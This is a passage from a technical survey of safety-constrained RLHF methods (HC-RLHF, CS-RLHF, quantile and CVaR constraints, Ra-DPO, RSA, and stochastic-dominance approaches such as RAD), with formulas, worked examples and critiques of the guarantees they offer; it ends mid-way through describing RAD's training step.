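Safe RLHF estimates the mean cost from samples, so a policy may meet the limit by luck. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, apply the Seldonian framework, a 2019 approach to machine learning in which an algorithm may decline to return a solution. The developer chooses δ, the largest acceptable probability of returning a model that breaks the limit. Their method, HC-RLHF, sets aside some prompts for a final test and trains on the rest under a tightened constraint:

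$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}_{\pi}[c]+K\,\hat{\mathbb{S}}_{\pi}[c]\;\le\;\tau,\qquad K=\frac{4\,t_B}{\sqrt{B}}+\frac{2\,t_n}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

Ê and Ŝ are the sample mean and standard deviation, B is the batch size, n is the number of test prompts, and t_B and t_n come from Student's t-distribution (about 1.28 for large samples and δ = 0.1). Chittepu and colleagues chose the factors 4 and 2 by experiment. The extra caution accounts for repeated checks of the constraint during training, which will make some policies look safer than they are.

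After training, the model answers the held-out prompts. HC-RLHF returns it only if

$$\bar c+t_n\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}\;\le\;\tau,$$

where c̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the costs of those answers. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can go back to the base model.

Passing this test is weak evidence that few replies are harmful. In the running example, 26% of the replies from the policy for λ ≈ 0.33 are harmful, but its mean cost is −0.1. With 4,000 test prompts and a limit of zero, this policy would pass about 97% of the time.

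The training constraint does more, because the standard deviation is sensitive to extreme costs. With batches of 128 responses and 4,000 test prompts, K is about 0.5, and the ideal policy gives harmful replies 12% of the time and almost never gives the catastrophic one. With batches of 2,048, K falls to about 0.15 and the share of harmful replies rises to 22%. The margin allows for sampling error, so it shrinks as the estimates improve.

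Chittepu and colleagues subtract the KL penalty from the reward, with β = 0.1, and leave the cost unchanged. Raising λ therefore doesn't strengthen the pull towards the reference policy, whereas in Safe RLHF it does. The final test doesn't include KL divergence.

They fine-tuned Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on the Alpaca data and trained the reward and cost models on BeaverTails preferences. GPT-4o mini compared the results with Safe RLHF. The overall ratings used safety prompts from the Safe RLHF project, and the other two ratings used 100 unseen prompts.

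| HC-RLHF against Safe RLHF: wins / ties / losses | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Overall, safety prompts | 28% / 55% / 17% | 35% / 45% / 20% |
| Helpfulness | 55% / 15% / 30% | 57% / 14% / 29% |
| Harmlessness | 46% / 25% / 29% | 49% / 18% / 33% |

HC-RLHF leads throughout, but the samples are small. Two equally harmless models would produce a gap as wide as 46 to 29 about 6% of the time.

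The team checked the guarantee by running HC-RLHF 30 times on Qwen2-1.5B with δ = 0.1 and measuring each resulting model's average cost on a large separate dataset. None exceeded the limit of zero. At the 95% confidence level, this rules out a failure rate above about 10%, which is just enough to support the guarantee. Every candidate passed the held-out test, so the experiment didn't show whether the test would catch an unsafe model.

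In another experiment on Llama-3.2-3B, HC-RLHF met limits of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12, while Safe RLHF did not meet the two strictest. The experiment had only one trial per limit.

It is unclear what these limits mean. Safe RLHF's cost model includes a safety-label term that makes zero the boundary between safe and unsafe responses. Chittepu and colleagues left this term out because they thought it artificially inflated and deflated costs. Without it, a mean cost below zero does not necessarily indicate a safe model. Setting the limit as a margin over the reference policy, as Huang and colleagues did, would have avoided this problem.

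### A fixed penalty and a new cost model

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, blame Safe RLHF's failures on the adaptive multiplier and on a cost model that reacts to alarming words in harmless answers. Their method, CS-RLHF, replaces both. It fixes λ and penalizes the policy only when its mean cost exceeds the limit d:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})-\lambda\max\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[c]-d,\;0\big).$$

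This looks like RePO, but the cut-off at zero applies after averaging, so safe responses can still offset harmful ones. Pandit and colleagues say that they enforce safety only in expectation. In the running example, any fixed λ above 0.305 gives the same policy as the average limit, with 28% harmful replies.

Their theorem, stated without the KL term, is that if rewards lie between −R_max and R_max and λ ≥ R_max/ε, the best policy exceeds the limit by at most ε. The proof assumes that the best compliant policy has a non-negative mean reward, which the reward bounds don't guarantee. A threshold of 2R_max/ε would fix the proof. Both thresholds are very conservative once there is a KL term. With R_max = 4 and ε = 0.1, the published threshold is 40, but λ = 0.305 is enough to remove the violation entirely in the example.

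During training, the cost update applies with full weight (20 in the listed settings) if a batch's mean cost is above the limit, and otherwise doesn't apply. Smaller batches leave less room for low-cost responses to offset high-cost ones. With one response per batch, the update would penalize only responses above the limit, much as RePO does. The KL penalty is included in the reward but not in the cost.

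The new cost model is a Llama-2 chat model with 7 billion parameters. Pandit and colleagues retrained its last six layers on 2,500 responses that people had labelled safe or unsafe based on their meaning. The responses included harmless answers with words such as "hacking", and harmful answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The cost model's score is the estimated probability that a response is harmful.

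This scale limits offsetting more than the fixed penalty does. No answer can score below 0, so a very safe answer can't cancel several harmful ones. With a perfect yes/no score, the mean cost would equal the share of harmful answers. But such a score doesn't measure severity. If the limit were 0.4, the ideal policy in the example would give harmful answers 40% of the time and catastrophic ones 5% of the time, ten times as often as with the graded cost and a limit of zero.

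The settings list limits of −0.4 and −0.5, which a score between 0 and 1 can never meet under the printed formula. These limits probably follow Safe RLHF's sign convention and stand for +0.4 and +0.5. If the code used the negative values literally, the penalty would never switch off, and training would amount to penalizing cost with a fixed weight.

Pandit and colleagues otherwise kept Safe RLHF's policy-training setup. Human judges compared CS-RLHF with Safe RLHF on 1,172 prompts. For harmlessness, they preferred CS-RLHF 677 times and Safe RLHF 455 times, and for helpfulness, 602 and 503 times. The team also changed the cost model and the training objective separately and tested the resulting models on JailbreakBench, a public set of 200 jailbreak prompts. People and WildGuard, a safety classifier from another group, judged the responses.

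| Cost model | Training objective | Safe, human judges | Safe and helpful, human judges | Safe, WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Adaptive multiplier | 57.0% | 47.0% | 53.0% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty | 67.5% | 62.5% | 63.5% |
| CS-RLHF | Adaptive multiplier | 71.0% | 64.5% | 68.0% |
| CS-RLHF | Fixed penalty | 91.5% | 85.5% | 93.5% |

Of the three papers, this one has the best-controlled comparison. Each change helps on its own, and the two together help more than the sum of their separate gains. The result is also more convincing because people and an outside classifier agree.

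In theory, the fixed penalty leads to the same policy as an adaptive multiplier, so its gain may come from the strength of the pressure during training. At the exact optimum, a λ of 20 and a λ of 30 should also give the same policy if both exceed the required multiplier. In practice, raising λ to 30 made all the tested responses safe by the paper's own cost model, but many became much less helpful. The developer therefore still has to tune λ, which the fixed penalty was supposed to make unnecessary.

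### What the guarantees cover

Both 2025 papers offer a guarantee. The CS-RLHF theorem applies to the exact optimum of its objective, which a neural network may not reach. HC-RLHF improves on this by testing the model that training actually produced, but its guarantee is still narrower than the word suggests.

The limit applies to the mean score from the learned cost model. If that model assigns a harmful answer a cost of −3, the answer helps the policy meet the limit. Using more test prompts makes the estimate of the mean more precise but doesn't correct the cost model's scoring errors.

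The guarantee also assumes that users send the same mix of prompts as the test set, and Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that rephrased or adversarial requests would weaken it. In the earlier mixture with 40% dangerous prompts, the policy trained on reward alone would pass easily, with a mean cost of −0.43. If the dangerous share rose to 60% after release, its mean cost would rise to +0.36.

With δ = 0.1, the whole procedure returns a model over the limit at most 10% of the time, but a model that passes may still have less than a 90% chance of meeting the limit. For example, if training always produced models slightly over the limit, every model that passed would exceed it. A developer who retrained after each failure and used fresh test prompts each time could then have up to a 41% chance of accepting such a model within five attempts.

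The t-test also assumes that the sample mean is normally distributed. Chittepu and colleagues offer Hoeffding's inequality as an alternative that requires only bounded costs. With 4,000 prompts and costs between −2 and +10, it requires a margin of about 0.20, compared with 0.04 for the t-test on the λ ≈ 0.33 policy.

The developer could use the same kind of test, with the same 4,000 responses, to limit the share of harmful responses instead of the mean cost. If 2% of the responses had costs above zero, the 90% upper bound on that share would be about 2.3%, however safe the other responses were.

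## 2025: constraints on quantiles and tail risk

A limit on the share of harmful responses can guide training as well as test the finished model. The developer picks a cost level t and a fraction ε, and requires

$$\Pr_{\pi}\big(c(x,y)>t\big)\;\le\;\varepsilon .$$

Optimization researchers call this a chance constraint, a term that *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) applies to language-model fine-tuning. It is also a limit on a quantile, because at most 5% of responses have a cost above t exactly when the 95% quantile of cost is at most t. Researchers have also used quantile constraints in reinforcement learning outside language models. In *Tilted Quantile Gradient Updates for Quantile-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Ruan and Geng argue that limits on average cost are popular because they are easy to implement, but that they don't keep a system safe with high probability.

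### A flat penalty on harmful responses

The probability of exceeding t is the mean of an indicator, 1[c > t], which is 1 for responses above t and 0 for all others. A mean is linear in the policy's probabilities, so the theory for average cost carries over unchanged. The best policy is

$$\pi_\kappa(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)-\kappa\,\mathbf 1[c(x,y)>t]}{\beta}\right),$$

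where the multiplier κ is now a flat penalty on every response above t. For a single prompt, κ has a formula. If p₀ is the share of responses above t after training on reward alone, and p₀ is over the limit, then

$$\kappa=\beta\left[\log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}-\log\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\right].$$

With many prompts, a binary search finds κ, just as it finds λ for an average limit.

In the four-reply example with β = 1, cutting the harmful share from 62% to 5% requires a penalty of about 3.42, and cutting it to 1% requires about 5.07. With the harmful share at 5%, the policy gives safe help 78% of the time, refuses 17% of the time, gives harmful help 4.4% of the time and gives catastrophic help 0.6% of the time.

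Safe responses can no longer offset harmful ones by having very low costs. But the constraint doesn't depend on how far a response exceeds the level. Both harmful replies receive the same penalty, so the odds between them stay the same as after reward training. Catastrophic help has the higher reward, so it makes up about 12.5% of the harmful replies, compared with 5% under the reference policy. A looser limit of 10% would halve the harmful share relative to the reference policy, but would raise the catastrophic reply's share of all responses from 1% to 1.25%.

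Lowering the KL coefficient β makes a larger share of the harmful replies catastrophic, from 28% at β = 0.5 to almost all at β = 0.1. A developer who lowers β and adjusts κ to keep the harmful share at 5% would see no change in the constrained quantity, even though the harmful replies became much worse.

Ordinary prompts still dilute dangerous ones, as they do under an average limit. With the earlier mix of 40% dangerous prompts, a 10% limit over all prompts allows up to 25% on the dangerous ones.

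### CVaR and its cut-off

The usual way to make severity count is to limit CVaR, the average cost of the worst fraction α of responses. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, a 2026 paper on safe reinforcement learning in general, gives the standard constraint: CVaR, taken over the upper tail of the cost, must stay below a threshold. A second way to write CVaR uses a cut-off η:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(c)=\min_{\eta}\Big\{\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[(c-\eta)^{+}\big]\Big\},$$

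where (c − η)⁺ is the amount by which the cost exceeds η, or zero if it doesn't. The best cut-off is the quantile where the tail begins.

For a fixed η, the expression in braces is linear in the policy's probabilities. CVaR is the minimum of these linear functions over η, so it is concave in the policy. The policies that satisfy an upper limit on CVaR therefore generally don't form a convex set, and a mixture of two acceptable policies can be unacceptable.

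Suppose the worst 10% of replies must have an average harm score of at most 3, where harmful help scores 3, catastrophic help scores 10 and a refusal scores −2. A policy that always gives harmful help meets this limit exactly. A policy that gives catastrophic help 4% of the time and otherwise refuses also meets it, because the worst 10% of its replies are 4% catastrophic help and 6% refusals, which average 2.8. But a policy that chooses between these two by coin toss for each prompt exceeds the limit. The worst 10% of its replies are 2% catastrophic help and 8% harmful help, which average 4.4.

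In finance, a limit on CVaR is known as the convex alternative to a limit on a quantile. There, an investor changes the payoffs while the probabilities of the scenarios stay fixed. Fine-tuning a language model instead changes the probabilities of its responses, and each response keeps its cost. As a result, the limit on a quantile is convex in the policy, while the limit on CVaR generally is not.

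Fixing η restores convexity and the familiar form of the solution:

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)-\frac{\lambda}{\alpha}\,\big(c(x,y)-\eta\big)^{+}}{\beta}\right).$$

With η = 0, the penalty is the same as RePO's. Any policy that meets the limit for one fixed η also meets the true CVaR limit, because the minimum over η cannot be higher. A poor choice of η therefore lowers the reward but does not break the CVaR limit, and a developer can solve the problem for several values of η and keep the best result. Updating η along with the policy takes less computation, but the search can settle on a local optimum.

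In the example, the policy with a 5% harmful share has an average cost of 1.44 in its worst tenth. Limiting CVaR to 1.44 gives a very different policy.

| Limit (β = 1) | Harmful share | Catastrophic help | Mean cost | Average cost of worst 10% | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cost at most 0 | 28% | 0.5% | 0.00 | 3.33 | 1.95 |
| Harmful share at most 5% | 5.0% | 0.6% | −0.93 | 1.44 | 1.71 |
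| Worst 10% cost at most 1.44 on average | 6.1% | 0.004% | −0.93 | 1.44 | 1.72 |

The CVaR limit allows slightly more harmful help but nearly eliminates the catastrophic reply. The chance constraint cuts the total harmful share by more than four fifths but leaves the catastrophic reply a little more common than the average limit does.

### Quantile-Guided Alignment

*Beyond Expectations* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2025) brought quantile constraints into RLHF with a method called Quantile-Guided Alignment. The user can ask for an improvement at any quantile of a reward, or at quantiles of several rewards at once. The method adds terms to the reward so that ordinary RLHF training enforces those requests.

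The exact solution suggests what such added terms should look like. Suppose the developer limits how often the cost exceeds each of m levels, t₁ to t_m. Each limit has its own multiplier, and the policy trains on

$$\hat r(x,y)=r(x,y)-\sum_{j=1}^{m}\kappa_j\,\mathbf 1[c(x,y)>t_j].$$

The penalty is a step function that rises once at each level. When the goal is to raise a low quantile of a reward, the steps instead penalize responses below the target.

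Two steps are enough to fix the weakness of the flat penalty in the four-reply example. Under the reference policy, the 95% quantile of cost is +3 and the 99.9% quantile is +10. Lowering the 95% quantile to −1 limits harmful replies to 5% in total, and lowering the 99.9% quantile to +3 limits catastrophic help to 0.1%. With β = 1, the total penalties are about 3.30 for harmful help and 5.25 for catastrophic help. The developer still has to choose both levels, and a response with a cost of 50 gets the same penalty as one with a cost of 10 unless there is another step between them. CVaR's penalty keeps growing with the cost. CVaR is one of the spectral risk measures, a family that *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) connects to a comparison with the reference policy at every level.

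Wang and colleagues tested their method on conversation and code generation. They report significantly better quality in the tails they targeted, with overall performance maintained. Doing both is easiest when the quantile and the average are of the same reward, since raising the worst scores also raises the mean. The trade-off is harder when the constraint is on a separate harm score. In the table above, moving from the average limit to the 5% limit lowers mean reward from 1.95 to 1.71.

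### Ra-DPO: tail risk in the distance from the reference policy

Zhang, Li and colleagues, in *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (2025), apply CVaR to the model's deviation from the reference policy rather than to harm. They worry that training may damage the original model's reasoning ability, and that a KL penalty measures only the average deviation.

Their method, Ra-DPO, works token by token. At each position in a response, it compares the probabilities that the two policies give to every possible next token z, and then adds up the results:

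$$D(x,y)=\sum_{i}\Phi_{z\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left(\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z\mid x,y_{<i})}{\pi(z\mid x,y_{<i})}\right).$$

Here y_{<i} is the text before position i and Φ is a risk measure. If Φ is the mean, D is a sum of KL divergences in the opposite direction from the usual penalty. Ra-DPO replaces the mean with CVaR or the entropic risk measure, which gives worse outcomes exponentially more weight.

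The choice between the mean and a tail average matters when the changes are concentrated on a few tokens. Suppose the reference policy gives one token a probability of 1%, and training cuts it to 0.01% while hardly changing the other probabilities. The mean log-ratio is only about 0.04, but the average over the 1% with the largest log-ratio is 4.6.

Ra-DPO adds these deviations to the DPO loss. In its second version, only the deviation along the rejected response produces a gradient, so training pushes the policy to stay close to the reference policy on that response.

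The team tested Ra-DPO with GPT-2 Large on film reviews and with two Pythia models, of 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, on 170,000 dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness. Ra-DPO usually ranked preference pairs as well as or better than TDPO, a token-level method based on the mean, and its KL divergence was lower. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, the second version of Ra-DPO had a length-adjusted win rate of 55.7%, compared with 53.0% for the better version of TDPO and 44.7% for DPO. The difference between the unadjusted win rates of Ra-DPO and TDPO was within the error margins.

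These results support the claim about drift. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that Ra-DPO may not be fully effective against harmful or toxic content. They recommend adding risk measures to Safe RLHF or SACPO instead, since both methods model cost.

### Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment

The same group followed up this suggestion in December 2025 with *Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization via Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025). Their method, RSA, aims to suppress rare, severe harm as well as drift. Like SACPO, it trains first on helpfulness and then on safety.

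In its theory, RSA applies a risk measure to the future reward and cost at each token. This nested risk measure is more cautious than a limit on the worst responses as a whole. For example, if it is computed over the worst half of outcomes at each of ten independent steps, the chance that a response falls in the worst half every time is about one in a thousand. A nested measure suits a model that writes one token at a time, but a developer can't tell from its setting what fraction of complete responses it protects against.

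RSA's training loss uses the DPO loss to compare a safer response with a more harmful one, relative to the helpfulness-trained policy, π_r. It applies the risk measure to the token log-ratios between π_r and the new policy, as in Ra-DPO, and includes no cost distribution. Harm enters only through the label for which response is safer. Pairs with a mildly harmful response get the same kind of label as pairs with a catastrophic one, so the loss doesn't distinguish which harms belong in the tail.

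The added term may work against the safety step. Its gradient comes from the deviation along the more harmful response, so training tends to preserve π_r's next-token probabilities on that text. In the four-reply example, π_r gives harmful replies 62% of the time.

The derivation also has gaps. It includes a KL term in both the reward objective and the cost constraint, so the exact solution divides the whole combined score by (1+λ)β, as in the published version of Safe RLHF. RSA's first step divides the reward by β alone, which makes the pull towards reward 1+λ times too strong. In the example with β = 1 and λ = 1, the harmful share is 6.6% under the exact formula and 14.6% under the stepwise one. The proof also changes the sign of the cost, although the preference labels should keep training in the right direction. Finally, it moves a minus sign inside the risk measure, which is valid for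 an average but not for CVaR. With CVaR, this can shift the emphasis from the tokens whose probability fell most to those whose probability rose most.

A method can work even if its derivation is flawed, particularly when developers tune its settings by experiment. The RSA team trained Alpaca-7B on about 27,000 preference pairs from the Safe RLHF project. They used DeepSeek-R1 to judge the helpfulness and harmlessness of responses to the same two sets of prompts that SACPO used. RSA combined helpfulness and harmlessness better than SACPO and Safe RLHF did, and its harmlessness scores varied less within categories of harm.

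A narrower spread of scores is encouraging, but the harmlessness set has only 83 prompts, too few to learn much about rare events. With one response per prompt, a kind of response that occurs 1% of the time has a 43% chance of never appearing.

Zhang and colleagues also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested it on R-Judge, a benchmark of multi-turn interactions. The results below are for the cases with injection attacks. Recall is the share of unsafe cases that a model flagged, and specificity is the share of safe cases that it left unflagged. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged cases that were unsafe.

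| Method | F1 | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 56.0% | 64.0% | 39.7% |
| SACPO | 62.5% | 83.0% | 22.9% |
| Ra-DPO, CVaR | 60.3% | 72.5% | 36.4% |
| RSA, entropic risk | 68.7% | 91.0% | 30.8% |
| RSA, CVaR | 68.8% | 81.0% | 49.1% |

RSA with CVaR has roughly twice SACPO's specificity and almost the same recall. The F1 scores are less impressive than they look, because a model that flagged every case would have an F1 of 65.1%, higher than SACPO's. This figure assumes a test of 200 unsafe and 214 safe cases, which is consistent with the percentages. The test also measures how well a model recognizes harm, not how often its own responses are harmful.

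### CVaR of the reward minus the KL penalty

Another line of work applies CVaR to the whole RLHF objective. Chaudhary and colleagues introduced risk-averse RLHF in 2024, and Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, extended it so that a user can choose the risk level α when running the model. Both start from the regularized reward of a response,

$$G(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

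and maximize its average over the worst fraction α of responses to each prompt. This is an objective, with no limit that the finished policy has to meet.

Liu and colleagues train one policy on many values of the risk level α, along with a second network that predicts the cut-off for each prompt and α. A small gating network uses α to weight several sets of parameter changes, which are applied to the language model. They test the method on Pythia-70M, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The single policy came close to policies trained separately for each α, and changing parameters gave more reliable control than stating the risk level in the prompt.

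When the KL penalty is placed inside CVaR, the ordinary RLHF optimum is also the best policy for every α. At that optimum, the closed form makes G equal to β log Z(x) for every response to a prompt, so the average of G over its worst 1% equals its overall mean. No policy has a higher mean G, and the average of a lower tail can never exceed the mean, so no policy can have a higher CVaR.

In the four-reply example with β = 1, each reply has G ≈ 1.96 at the optimum. Catastrophic help has a reward of 4, but its probability has risen almost eightfold, and the penalty of about 2.04 cancels the difference. A user could set α to 1 or 0.01, and the ideal policy would still give harmful replies 62% of the time. (If the reward measured safety, the ideal policy would be safer, but α still wouldn't affect it.)

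Real training stops short of the optimum, and a network can't represent every policy. Differences between risk levels α in experiments must come from these two limits, because α changes which errors training corrects first. For α to affect the optimal policy, CVaR has to apply to the reward or cost alone, with the KL penalty outside it.

### How many responses a tail estimate needs

A limit on the 99% quantile is met if at most one response in a hundred exceeds it. The sample sizes below come from the binomial distribution and assume that responses are independent.

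| Aim, when 1% of responses exceed the level | Responses needed |
|---|---|
| A 95% chance of seeing at least one | 299 |
| Estimate the share with a standard error of a fifth of its value | About 2,500 |
| Estimate the share with a standard error of a tenth of its value | About 9,900 |
| Collect 128 of them on average | 12,800 |

On average, a batch of 128 responses contains 1.28 whose cost is above the true 99% quantile, and 28% of batches contain none. The estimated 99% quantile in a batch of this size is the second-highest cost. In 90% of batches, that cost lies between the true 96.3% and 99.7% quantiles, a range that may include both minor and disastrous failures.

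Another problem with CVaR is that the usual estimate is too low on average, because it uses the cut-off that minimizes CVaR on the sampled responses. In the example, the worst 1% of the reference policy's responses are all catastrophic, so its true CVaR is 10. Estimates from batches of 128 average only about 7.5, since many batches contain one catastrophic response or none. A multiplier that responds to these estimates can fall while the policy is still over the limit.

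Averaging over the past hundred batches of 128 reduces the standard error of a 1% share to about a tenth of that share. But the policy changes over those batches, and Safe RLHF's first round lasted only about 300 steps, so the average may not describe the current policy.

Constraints on each prompt require even more data, since a developer would need hundreds of responses to every prompt to locate its 99% quantile. The cut-off network in Liu and colleagues' method reduces the number needed by learning from similar prompts, but it can't remove the noise in the policy updates, where each response in the tail has a weight of 1/α, or 100 for the worst 1%.

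Sampling harmful responses on purpose is more direct. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) notes that ordinary RLHF may rarely sample low-reward outputs. Its method learns a separate sampling distribution that produces them more often, so the model gets more updates on rare failures. If 20% of the samples came from the worst 1% of responses, a batch of 128 would contain about 26 such responses. To estimate the true tail, a trainer would then have to weight each sample by the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the sampling distribution. A few very large ratios can make the estimate noisy again.

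A developer can also apply the tail limit after training, when the policy is fixed and every sample contributes to the same estimate. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) calibrate a black-box model this way in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*. Their method controls any risk measure that is a weighted average of quantiles, including CVaR, with a chosen level of confidence. It also corrects for disagreement between an automatic scoring model and human judges, which collecting more automatic scores would not remove.

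## 2026: requiring less harm than the reference policy at every level

To limit a quantile or CVaR, the developer has to choose a fraction of responses and an acceptable cost, and covering everything from mild to catastrophic harm takes many such choices. The developer can instead take all the limits from the reference policy's cost distribution by requiring first-order stochastic dominance, which means that the trained policy exceeds each cost level no more often than the reference policy does.

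*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, published in March 2026, added the condition to Safe RLHF with a method called Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD). RAD trains with a relaxed version of the condition, which guarantees much less than the strict version.

### The strict constraint and its multiplier

The strict constraint is

$$\Pr_{\pi}(c>t)\;\le\;\Pr_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(c>t)\qquad\text{for every cost level } t .$$

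*Stability and sensitivity of optimization problems with first order stochastic dominance constraints* (Dentcheva, Henrion and Ruszczyński, 2007) treats such a condition as a continuum of probability constraints, one for each level. In fine-tuning, the reference policy is frozen, so the right-hand side is a fixed number for each level t. This makes each constraint an ordinary chance constraint that is linear in the trained policy's probabilities, and its multiplier acts as a flat penalty.

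A response pays the penalty for every level that its cost exceeds. Together these penalties form a function u(c) that never falls as the cost rises, and the best policy is

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)-u(c(x,y))}{\beta}\right).$$

Dentcheva and Ruszczyński (2004), in *Optimization Under First Order Stochastic Dominance Constraints*, proved a corresponding result for optimization in general: the multipliers are piecewise constant, nondecreasing functions. Training with an expected-cost constraint adjusts only the slope of a straight-line penalty, λc, while training with a dominance constraint has to find the penalty's whole shape.

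To see this in the running example, suppose a fifth of the refusals also offer a safe alternative, which users like as much as the catastrophic reply. With β = 1, the probabilities are as follows.

| Reply | Reward | Cost | Reference | Reward only | With dominance | Penalty u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 0 | −2 | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Refusal with alternative | 4 | −2 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0 |
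| Safe help | 2 | −1 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Harmful help | 3 | +3 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| Catastrophic help | 4 | +10 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 1.69 |

Training on reward alone raises the share of replies that cost more than −1 from 20% to 35%, and the share that cost more than +3 from 1% to 4.4%. The dominance constraint brings both back to the reference figures, with a penalty of 0.69 for exceeding −1 and a further 1.00 for exceeding +3. There is no penalty for exceeding −2, because only 42% of replies do so and the limit is 50%. The mean reward still doubles, from 1.61 to 3.21, mostly because better refusals replace bare ones. (In the original four-reply example, reward rises with cost at every step, so the best policy under strict dominance is the reference policy itself.)

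The acceptable policies form a convex set, but dominance constraints in general don't guarantee this. *Convexification of Stochastic Ordering* (Dentcheva and Ruszczyński, 2004) gives a counterexample with two equally likely events. A benchmark bet pays −1 in one event and +1 in the other. The reverse bet has the same distribution, so both satisfy the constraint. Holding half of each always pays 0, which does not dominate the benchmark because it never pays +1. As with a limit on a quantile, the set is convex in fine-tuning because fine-tuning changes probabilities instead of payoffs.

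In *Stochastic dominance-constrained Markov decision processes*, Haskell and Jain (2012) used the same kind of linearity for decisions made over time. They expressed dominance over a fixed benchmark as linear constraints on how often a policy takes each action in each state, so linear programming can find the best policy. The multiplier again acts as a term added to the reward.

Their main results use a weaker condition, second-order dominance. For costs, it compares the average excess over each level instead of the frequency of exceeding it:

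$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[(c-t)^{+}\big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(c-t)^{+}\big]\qquad\text{for every } t .$$

*Optimization with stochastic dominance constraints* (Dentcheva and Ruszczyński, 2004) showed that the multipliers are then concave utility functions. For costs, this means the penalty never flattens out as harm gets worse. The weaker condition also leaves more room to improve helpfulness. In the original four-reply example with β = 1, it lets safe help replace refusals as long as harmful replies become rarer. Refusals fall from 50% to 23%, and harmful replies from 20% to 15%.

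Strict dominance is also difficult to apply in practice. Dentcheva, Henrion and Ruszczyński require it only over a bounded range of levels, because at extreme levels the probabilities for both distributions approach 0 or 1 and neither can be strictly better. A developer would have to choose the range and estimate how often the policy exceeds each level within it, including levels it almost never exceeds.

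The constraint also compares harm scores across all prompts together, not prompt by prompt. Suppose the reference policy's answers score −2 (safe) on half of the prompts and +3 (harmful) on the other half. A policy that swaps these scores between the halves has the same overall distribution, so it satisfies the constraint even though it gives harmful answers to every prompt that the reference policy answered safely.

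### Dominance between preferred and rejected responses

Language-model training first used dominance as a condition on preference scores, with no separate measure of harm. Melnyk, Mroueh and colleagues noted in *Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport* (2024) that DPO scores responses by their log-ratio to the reference policy and tries to make each preferred response score higher than the rejected one in the same pair. Their method, AOT, instead requires the scores of preferred responses as a group to dominate those of rejected ones.

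Suppose the preferred responses in three pairs score 3, −1 and 1, and the rejected ones score 2, 0 and −2. In the second pair, the rejected response scores higher. But when each group is sorted, the preferred scores are −1, 1 and 3 and the rejected scores are −2, 0 and 2. Each preferred score is higher than the rejected score of the same rank, so dominance holds. AOT doesn't need paired responses, so it can train on separate collections of good and bad ones. In a version for paired data, the log-odds of the preferred response over the rejected one must dominate the same log-odds under the reference policy.

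AOT sorts both sets of scores, matches them in order and penalizes any preferred score that doesn't exceed its match by a margin. Optimal transport, the study of the most efficient way to turn one distribution into another, justifies this method. When the penalty for a match is a convex function of the difference between two numbers, matching in sorted order always minimizes the total penalty.

At the time of publication, a model that Melnyk and colleagues trained from Merlinite-7B was among the highest-scoring 7-billion-parameter models on AlpacaEval. But AOT limits harm only to the extent that the preference labels reflect it.

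### How RAD works

RAD keeps the reward, the cost model and the KL penalty from Safe RLHF but replaces the limit on mean cost. Write Q_π(q) for the q-quantile of the policy's costs. RAD adds up the improvements over the reference policy across all quantiles:

$$G(\pi)=\int_0^1\big(Q_{\text{ref}}(q)-Q_{\pi}(q)\big)^{+}dq .$$

It then solves

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad G(\pi)\ge\kappa .$$

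Here κ is the required total improvement, measured in cost points.

Like AOT, RAD turns its measure into a transport problem. For example, a policy might have sampled costs of −3 and 1, and the reference policy costs of 0 and 4. Matching them in order gives an improvement of 3 for each pair. Matching −3 with 4 and 1 with 0 gives improvements of 7 and 0, an average of 3.5. The smallest average is 3, which equals G.

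Small changes in the costs can change the best matching abruptly, so RAD lets each sampled cost partially match several reference costs. A term with coefficient χ rewards spreading the matches out. Sinkhorn's algorithm solves this smoothed problem by repeatedly rescaling the rows and columns of a table of matches until every row and column has the right total. As χ approaches zero, the result approaches G.

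Each training step then works as follows:

1. The trainer samples responses, scores them with the cost model and computes the quantiles of their costs.
2. Sinkhorn's algorithm matches these quantiles with those of the reference policy. Differentiating the result gives a weight g_i, the rate at which total improvement grows as quantile q_i falls.
3. Each response gets the score

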